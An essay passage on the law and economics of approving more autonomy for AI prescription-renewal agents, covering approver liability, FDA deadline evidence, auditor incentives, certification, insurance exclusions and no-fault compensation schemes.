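In the earlier example, delay seriously harmed 12 patients per 100,000 renewals when doctors signed, and the agent injured five when it worked alone. Approval is better for patients, but if the public blames an official for the five injuries and gives no credit for sparing the 12, the official is better off refusing.

#### Adding damages to the decision

Damages change the decision in a different way. Suppose the authority cares only about money, not public blame. Half the agents that developers submit are sound and would injure five patients per 100,000 renewals. The other half are faulty and would injure 20, which is worse than leaving renewals to doctors. A careful review costs the authority $200,000 and always distinguishes sound agents from faulty ones. Each approval covers 100,000 renewals and brings in $500,000 in license fees.

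| The authority's liability | What it does | Average injuries per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Approves every agent without a review | 12.5 |
| Liability for gross negligence | Reviews every agent and approves the sound ones | 8.5 |
| Full liability for any injury after an approval | Refuses every agent | 12 |

An authority that is immune from liability earns $500,000 per application if it skips the review, but averages only $50,000 if it pays for a review and rejects the half of agents that are faulty. Under full liability, approving even a sound agent earns it $500,000 but costs it $5 million in damages. Liability for gross negligence works best here, provided courts treat skipping the review as grossly negligent. The authority would owe $20 million for each faulty agent it approved without review, so the review is worth its price. After a careful review, it would owe nothing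 for the five patients whom a sound agent injures.

An ordinary negligence rule would give the same result if courts never made mistakes. But the authority gains only $50,000 on average from reviewing an application, so it would do better to refuse every application if courts wrongly found a careful review negligent in more than 2 percent of claims. This is a good reason to limit an approver's liability to serious failures, at least when the approver gains little from approving.

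However, no liability rule removes the fear of blame. Suppose each injury also costs the authority the equivalent of $120,000 in hostile hearings and budget cuts. The five injuries from a sound agent then cost it $600,000, which is more than the fee, so it refuses under all three rules. The authority would choose correctly if it had to pay for the harm from refusals as well as approvals, since refusing a sound agent would cost it $12 million and approving it $5 million. But the 12 patients who suffer after a refusal can rarely show that the refusal caused their harm.

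### Are drug regulators too cautious?

The best evidence on public approvers comes from the FDA, which has approved more than a thousand new drugs. The agency is immune from most claims over its judgments, so fear of damages cannot be the main cause of any excess caution. In the 1950s, it approved most new medicines within a few months. According to the Harvard News Office, reviews grew longer as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

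Slow reviews can also mean that companies never develop some drugs, which is even harder to notice than a delay. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, summarizes a study of drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 in which manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA's reviews took longer. The slow reviews may have discouraged manufacturers, but drugs for some diseases may be harder both to develop and to review.

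In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how strict the FDA should be if it considered both the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and the harm of rejecting an effective drug. Under the usual standard for a clinical trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The researchers estimated both harms using data on the death and disability that each disease causes in the United States, then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would minimize the total expected harm for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death.

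| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

On these figures, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose from a useless drug, and too lax for prostate cancer. The percentages depend on the losses the researchers assumed and how likely they thought a new drug was to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version under the same title in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

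A single pass mark for AI agents would probably cause the same problem. Going without insulin for a week can kill a patient, which isn't true of acne cream. An approver could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for an agent that renews insulin than for one that renews acne cream, if patients run out of insulin while waiting for a doctor.

#### What deadlines do

An approver can also be too hasty if it is punished for delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. It had 6 months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review a standard one, and the standard deadline was later cut to 10. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many deadlines.

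Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the review deadlines introduced in 1992, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. Before then, approvals did not peak at six months.

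The researchers then compared 337 drugs from the deadline years, controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind of label warning, as other drugs did. They had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that the agency had rushed the last stage of review, when it settles the label and the plan for managing risks.

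The safety finding is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had an interest in the answer, but the number of drugs with problems is small. In an earlier version of the research, which Carpenter corrected in 2008, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, against 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

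There is therefore good evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, and weaker evidence that the rushed approvals were less safe. Carpenter and colleagues write that an agency's errors are "differentially observable". Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty follows quickly, whereas the harm from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. The change in timing alone shows that Congress, by making delay visible, pushed a largely immune agency toward approval without changing its liability. Patients also benefited from faster reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

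### Auditors in Gujarat

A private certifier usually has more to lose by refusing than an official does, because the applicant can take its business elsewhere. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants likely to cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its license for inaccurate reports. But before the experiment described below, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors presumably made up the readings.

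Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
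- An independent agency rechecked 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

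The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The results also come from one industry in one state, where cheating was widespread. AI certifiers may be more honest to begin with.

The Gujarat experiment still shows a weakness in the usual rules on independence. California's SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but it lets the company choose and pay its assessor. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report favorably even without such fees, because they could lose the customer after an unfavorable report.

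Rechecking may be easier for AI than for pollution. Smoke from a chimney changes from hour to hour, but a second tester can run the same version of an agent on the same 2,000 drug combinations. Repeating the tests would catch a certifier that invented results or skipped tests, but the second tester would have to write its own list of tests to catch the missed fault in the clinic example.

### Competition among certifiers

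Legal protection can make a lenient certifier more attractive. Suppose two licensed certifiers charge the same fee, but one requires the developer to spend $150,000 a year on monitoring by pharmacists and the other does not. If certificates have no legal effect, the strict certifier's certificate may be worth the extra cost because hospitals trust it more. If both certificates give immunity, the lenient one protects the developer equally well in court and saves it $150,000 a year. The developer will choose the strict certifier only if customers would pay at least that much more for its certificate. They may not, especially if the law also protects a clinic that uses a certified agent.

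Credit ratings offer some evidence that certifiers respond to this pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Dean Ball's plan discourages developers from choosing a reckless certifier, because they would lose their liability protection if the state revoked that certifier's license. But if one lenient certifier served 60 percent of the market, officials might well hesitate to revoke its license, because doing so would remove protection from hundreds of companies at once, including careful ones. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, is more direct because it removes the developer's choice of certifier. A state could keep some specialization by drawing at random from a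 short list of certifiers qualified to test prescription agents.

Making the certifier liable also discourages leniency, but a certifier that fears a $1 million claim after every injury may refuse sound agents, as the fully liable authority in the earlier table did. Combining liability for serious failures with random assignment and rechecks would work better. The rechecks would also show whether a certifier had failed seriously, which an injured patient would otherwise struggle to prove.

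### What developers apply for and what they disclose

A safe harbor makes approval more valuable, so more developers will seek it. This is good if they would otherwise have raised the limit with no outside check. Under a voluntary scheme with no legal benefit, a cautious lawyer may advise against applying, because the application creates a record of known risks that a plaintiff can later use.

Developers with poor systems will also apply. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models this problem for drugs, where companies often know more about a product than the FDA does. A company that knows its drug doesn't work will still pay for a trial if the reward for approval, multiplied by the chance of passing by luck, exceeds the cost of the trial. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might consider a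 looser standard for less lucrative drugs, because companies have less reason to test those they know don't work.

By the same calculation, the test should be stricter when approval brings legal protection. Suppose it costs a developer $200,000 to apply, and a faulty agent has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $3 million, a developer that knows about the fault has an expected payoff of only $150,000 and doesn't apply. If a safe harbor adds $2 million to the value of approval, the expected payoff rises to $250,000 and the developer applies. To deter it again, the certifier would have to cut a faulty agent's chance of passing below 4 percent. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* notes that its model lets a company keep the full reward even if its drug turns out not to work, and that later checks would probably reduce false approvals. A safe harbor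 that ends when a fault comes to light would have a similar effect.

#### When concealment pays

How a safe harbor affects disclosure depends on whether a developer keeps its protection after hiding something. In the hidden-fault case, suppose the higher limit would earn the developer $2 million, and its chance of approval is 40 percent if it discloses its failed trials and 90 percent if it conceals them. Disclosure is then worth $800,000 on average and concealment $1.8 million, so a developer that keeps its protection either way has a strong financial reason to conceal the trials.

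Now suppose that a developer loses its protection if it conceals results, and that the fault would cause $3 million in damages on average. If injured patients could prove the concealment half the time, concealing the trials would be worth $450,000, and the developer would do better to disclose them. If patients could prove it only a quarter of the time, concealment would be worth $1.125 million, which is more than disclosure would be worth. In this example, the threat of losing protection deters concealment only if patients can prove it at least 37 percent of the time.

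The rules on evidence therefore matter as much as the forfeiture clause. An approver can require developers to number every trial before running it, so that omitting one later leaves a gap in the sequence. A legislature can let patients prove concealment themselves instead of waiting for an agency to find it. Some drug claims have failed because the agency had made no such finding.

Forfeiture could reward ignorance, because a developer that runs no trials has nothing to conceal. The legislature could avoid this by protecting a developer only against claims over risks that it had tested for and reported. A developer that never tested for drug interactions would then have no protection if a drug interaction hurt a patient.

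### Conditions to build into an approval

Forfeiture deals with dishonest applications, but an honest developer and a careful approver can still make mistakes. An approval can include other conditions that limit the damage from a wrong approval and make a wrong refusal less likely.

#### Staged increases

An official who fears blame may agree to a small increase after refusing a large one. If the first stage covers 10,000 renewals, the faulty agent from the earlier example would injure about two patients before the official decided whether to continue, compared with 20 under full approval. But small stages reveal little about rare injuries. A stage of 1,000 renewals, the size of the second phase in Utah, would usually produce no injuries whether the agent was sound or faulty. Officials would need about 15,000 renewals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one injury from the faulty agent.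 In a short stage, they should therefore look at more common warning signs, such as how often doctors disagree with the agent.

Staging can also show when refusing an increase was wrong. If the state lets the agent work alone in randomly chosen clinics and keeps doctors' signatures in others, it can count the patients injured by delay. If there were 12 injuries per 100,000 renewals with signatures and five without, a study of about 270,000 renewals in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Six clinics of the usual size in each group would handle that many renewals in a year. Officials could then cite the results if somebody blamed them for an injury in a clinic where the agent worked alone.

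#### Expiry dates

Without an expiry date, an outdated approval continues until somebody acts. If the approval ends after a year, as the first term of Utah's agreement with Doctronic did, an official has to look at the evidence before the agent can continue. But an official who fears blame can let a beneficial approval lapse without having to defend a refusal. The FDA's experience with deadlines also suggests that renewals might pile up just before the expiry date.

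An agent can also change the day after renewal, so a state could combine a fixed end date with the rule that Feng and colleagues propose for certificates. An approval would then end after a major change or after 12 months, whichever came first.

#### A duty to lower the limit

An expiry date lets an approver correct a mistake at the next renewal, but patients may need protection the same week. Giving an authority more power to intervene may not be enough. In 2007 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to order studies and label changes after approval. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no overall change in the time to the first safety action, although some actions came sooner. This is a reason to decide in advance what will trigger intervention, though it doesn't prove that the new powers were useless,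 since the drugs and their risks may also have changed.

The number of injuries that triggers a return to doctors' signatures should be chosen carefully. Suppose agents across a state handle a million renewals a year. Sound agents would injure about four patients a month, so a trigger of three injuries would cancel a beneficial increase almost at once. If the trigger were ten injuries in a month, sound agents would reach it only about once in 90 months. Faulty agents would injure about 17 patients a month and would have a 97 percent chance of reaching it in the first month. These odds assume that doctors recognize and report every injury promptly, which they won't, so a real trigger should also count near misses that pharmacists catch.

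The duty should fall first on the developer and the clinic, since they can change the setting the same afternoon. Similarly, under Zhang and Xu's proposal, a digital platform required to accept a certified agent could refuse it again as soon as the agent failed the standard. Doctors would start signing the prescription agent's prescriptions again once injuries reached the trigger number, without waiting for a state hearing.

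Companies may worry that lowering the limit will look like an admission of fault. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective, and a state could write the same rule into its approval scheme. The developer would then keep its protection for earlier renewals if it lowered the limit on time, but lose protection for every later renewal if it did not.

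## Who is able to pay: contracts, insurance and public funds

An agent can still injure someone after a higher autonomy limit has been carefully approved, and the legally responsible party may not bear the loss. Contracts shift costs between the developer and the clinic, and insurers pay on behalf of either.

### Contracts between developers and deployers

Developers usually limit what they owe their business customers. A disclaimer states that the developer does not promise the system will work well. A liability cap sets the most the developer will pay the customer. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues.

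OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic and other model suppliers have comparable terms. Several suppliers also indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not bodily injury claims.

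The prescription agent's developer may be a customer of this kind. If it pays a model supplier $400,000 a year and the fault lies in the supplier's model, it can recover at most $400,000, however many patients sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. A supplier can reasonably answer that it cannot price the risk of uses it never sees, though this is less convincing if it advertises the model for medical work.

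None of these clauses binds the patient, who never agreed to them. The cap limits what the clinic can recover from the developer, but the patient can still sue the developer for the full loss. A patient may have accepted the clinic's own terms, but courts are wary of waivers in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a patient's release of a hospital from liability for negligence. The EU's Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract, and Utah restricts such disclaimers in its pilots.

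### Following the $1 million

Suppose the clinic pays the developer $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A jury puts 70 percent of the fault for the patient's $1 million loss on the developer and 30 percent on the clinic. The clinic's malpractice policy covers the claim, and the state applies joint and several liability.

The patient collects the full $1 million from the clinic's insurer. The insurer can seek reimbursement from the developer in the clinic's place, but the cap limits its claim just as it would limit the clinic's. The insurer recovers $60,000 instead of $700,000, so the developer bears 6 percent of the loss despite being mostly at fault.

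| Situation | Patient receives | Clinic's insurer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic insured, no cap | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Clinic insured, $60,000 cap | $1,000,000 | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| Clinic insolvent and uninsured | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, in a state with several liability | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Clinic insolvent and uninsured, developer immune | $0 | $0 | $0 |

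In the second row, the patient could instead collect from the developer, which would then claim $300,000 from the clinic's insurer and bear $700,000 itself. The patient's choice moves $640,000 from one company to the other without changing what the patient receives. A developer can guard against this by requiring the clinic to indemnify it against patients' claims, but an indemnity from an insolvent clinic is worth little.

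The clinic's insolvency matters less if it had kept its insurance, because American liability policies generally still pay after the policyholder goes bankrupt. The liability cap may be unenforceable in the hidden-fault case, since many states do not let a company use a cap to escape liability for fraud or gross negligence.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance neither mentions AI nor excludes it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), says traditional policies still cover many AI losses but warns that this can change at the next renewal.

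#### Exclusions

In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. One removes bodily injury, among other things, from general liability cover. Another removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

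CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Fathom, which campaigned for California's certification bill, sponsored the CSIS study. Insurers with permission to use the exclusions might never use them. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so, and in July the Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would recommend that clients go elsewhere.

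The products exclusion could hurt the patient most, because a developer would normally rely on its products coverage to pay for an injury. Malpractice insurance would usually cover the clinic's prescribing mistakes, and these forms do not change that. But W.R. Berkley, another insurer, has written a broader exclusion for some professional policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a malpractice policy had that wording, the patient's lawyer could remove the clinic's coverage just by blaming the agent in the complaint.

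Even without an exclusion, a policy may not cover an agent's mistake. Errors-and-omissions insurance generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the policyholder, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the British law firm Stewarts. If a company is strictly liable for an agent's mistake, its insurer might therefore dispute the claim on the grounds that nobody at the company did anything wrong.

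#### Policies for agents

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla, a specialist, offers limits of up to $25 million and tests models before it covers them, but avoids anything related to medical diagnostics. Armilla might well treat a check for drug interactions as too close to diagnosis.

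From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized American businesses whose agents exceed their authority, act without required approval or produce unsafe outputs. The policy can cover bodily injury claims, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Of these three kinds of cover, the one for unsafe outputs would matter most to the clinic after an authorized increase, because the agent would no longer need a doctor's approval for the drugs on the list.

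These limits are high enough to cover one patient's injury, but not a fault that injures many patients. If the same missed interaction injured 50 patients who each lost $1 million, a $25 million policy would cover half the loss. Insurers fear many simultaneous claims because they normally rely on customers' losses being independent of each other. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to grow. They may be right about isolated injuries, but a larger market does not by itself prevent one model's fault from causing claims against thousands of customers.

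#### Certificates and cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, offers up to $50 million of insurance cover for AI agents certified under its standard, AIUC-1. In February 2026, the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first with such a policy in force, after a process that AIUC says includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks (AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026)).

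*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate also chooses which agent and tools the audit covers. AIUC's founders reply that a lenient certificate would cost AIUC money in claims. This gives AIUC a better incentive than the Gujarat pollution auditors had, but the incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk.

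#### When autonomy rises during the policy

No insurer appears to have published a policy that specifically requires notice when an agent's autonomy limit is raised, but ordinary insurance law can create a similar duty when a customer renews its policy. Suppose a clinic truthfully tells its insurer in January that a doctor signs every prescription, then in April lets an AI agent renew prescriptions unsupervised. If the agent hurts a patient in June, an American insurer would probably have to pay, unless the policy required the clinic to report changes. If the clinic gives the same answer when it renews its policy the next January, the answer will be false, and the insurer may be able to refuse claims or cancel the policy. The clinic would be safer getting the insurer's written agreement before making the change.

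### The British rule that the insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* spares people injured by self-driving vehicles most of these disputes. Part 1 makes the insurer directly liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian does not have to find a fault in the software or prove that anyone was careless, although the insurer can pay less if the pedestrian was partly to blame.

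The insurer cannot use the policy's terms to avoid paying an injured outsider. It can refuse a policyholder's own injury claim if the policyholder caused the accident by making a prohibited change to the software or failing to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. If such an accident injures an outsider, the insurer must still pay but may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.

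After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone who would have been liable to the injured person, such as the manufacturer. This claim depends on what the manufacturer owed the injured person, so a cap in the manufacturer's contract with the vehicle's owner should not reduce it. If the clinic's insurer had the same right, it could avoid the $60,000 cap.

The rule took effect in April 2021 and does not apply in Northern Ireland, as Goudkamp notes. It covers only vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely in at least some circumstances. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with formal authorization. Official approval therefore gives injured people a guaranteed payer without excusing the manufacturer. No well-known judgment has yet tested the rule.

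### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a nuclear accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit.

The operator of a large nuclear reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator of such a reactor contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators pay these contributions only after an accident, and at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The insurance covers anyone who is liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims do not have to find the one company that can pay.

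For damage above the liability limit, the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary for full compensation, but sets no money aside. European countries under the Paris Convention add public money to private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the participating states together.

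The American scheme has never had to cover a very large accident, and no accident has required its second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

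#### Copying the scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Only the developer would be liable, strictly and up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout answers the objection that a cap encourages carelessness by noting that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A legal cap well above the developer's assets, with compulsory insurance, would leave more money for victims than unlimited liability would. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would lead companies to cut back their activity rather than take more care.

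Other proposals copy the second layer. One in Lawfare would make the remaining frontier companies together pay whatever a failed company could not, with riskier companies paying more. An industry group led by AIUC has sketched a plan for about $500 million of private AI insurance, backed by a shared fund in the low tens of billions. But AIUC's own severe scenario has about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, so even that fund could leave most of those losses unpaid.

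The nuclear comparison is weak in other ways. The United States has about 100 reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. Officials or courts would also have to decide which events the scheme covers. Price-Anderson stops companies from using some of their usual defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that even Three Mile Island did not qualify. The clinic's patient would almost certainly fall outside a scheme for catastrophes and still depend on ordinary law.

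### Vaccine injuries

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays individuals for vaccine injuries. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines, and Congress feared shortages. Since 1988, people injured by vaccines the program covers have had to claim from a federal fund before they can sue a manufacturer. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

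Claimants do not have to prove that a vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. If an injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant must prove causation. Awards cover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit that Congress has not changed since 1986. If $400,000 of the $1 million loss in the clinic example were for pain and suffering, the patient would receive $850,000 under this limit.

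By 2025, the program had accepted about 12,000 claims, rejected slightly more and paid out over $5 billion. It also pays reasonable legal fees for many unsuccessful claims, so people with modest injuries can find lawyers. But contested cases often take years. Claimants who reject the program's decision can sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue the vaccine's design was defective.

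Claims for Covid-19 vaccine injuries went to a separate federal program. Manufacturers had stronger immunity, and injured people had no comparable route through the courts. By mid-2025, people had filed roughly 14,000 Covid-related claims, and the program had paid only a few dozen. A compensation program therefore doesn't guarantee that injured people will get much from it.

#### Could a levy pay for AI injuries?

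Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh (2021) listed no-fault compensation among the options for medical AI. Under such a scheme, patients would not have to show what went wrong inside the model. But a table of covered injuries would be harder to write for AI than for vaccines, because agents do many different jobs and their mistakes can change with each update.

The cost could also be prohibitive. A 75-cent levy on each prescription renewal would raise $1 million from about 1.33 million renewals. In the earlier example, a sound agent seriously injures five patients per 100,000 renewals, or about 67 patients in 1.33 million. If each patient loses $1 million, the levy would have to be $50 per renewal to cover them all, but the agent saves the clinic only about $4 of a doctor's time per renewal. The clinic would go back to having doctors sign renewals, and serious injuries would rise from five to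 12 per 100,000.

The levy has this effect because it charges for the injuries the agent causes, while nobody pays for the injuries caused by delay. Strict liability has the same problem when damages are this large compared with the price. A state that wants no-fault compensation for injuries caused by a beneficial agent could fund it from general taxes, since the public gains from the shorter waits. It could instead compensate only patients who would have won a lawsuit if the approval had not protected the developer.

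### Should protection require a guaranteed source of compensation?

A rule that takes away a patient's claim should give the patient another way to recover the loss. The Supreme Court came close to that reasoning when it upheld the Price-Anderson Act's liability limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It found the scheme was a reasonable substitute for ordinary damages, but did not decide whether the Constitution requires such a substitute.

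Compulsory liability insurance is not enough by itself, because it pays only what the policyholder owes. If the approval gives the developer complete immunity, neither the developer nor its insurer owes anything, and the patient would get no money from a $25 million policy. A legislature could solve this by capping the developer's liability instead of removing it, as the SAFETY Act does for anti-terrorism technology. It could also make the insurer directly liable, as Britain does, or create a public fund.

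The amount of insurance required should depend on how many people one fault could injure before anyone stops it. If AI agents across a state handle a million renewals a year, the fault in the earlier example would injure about 17 patients in a month. A state that expects to discover a fault within a month might require at least $17 million of cover, or $1 million per patient. Current AI policies reach that amount, although an insurer may not offer it for medical work.

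Small developers would object that the insurance requirement favors large companies. But if it applied only to developers that want legal protection, an uninsured startup could still raise its system's autonomy limit with approval and face ordinary liability law. The objection is stronger if no insurer will sell the policy. The state could then sell the insurance itself, but it should first find out whether insurers lack data or have found a danger that the approver missed. Even a large fund may not be enough for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that nobody can pay for such harm afterward and that only regulation in advance can work.

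For smaller injuries, a guarantee should last as long as patients can sue. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If an insured developer's agent injures a patient in 2027, but the developer has closed and its policy has ended by the time the patient sues in 2029, such a policy would not cover the claim. The state could require developers to prepay for cover that lasts several years after they close. It could also allow the higher autonomy limit only while the developer is insured, so that doctors resume signing prescriptions the day the policy lapses.
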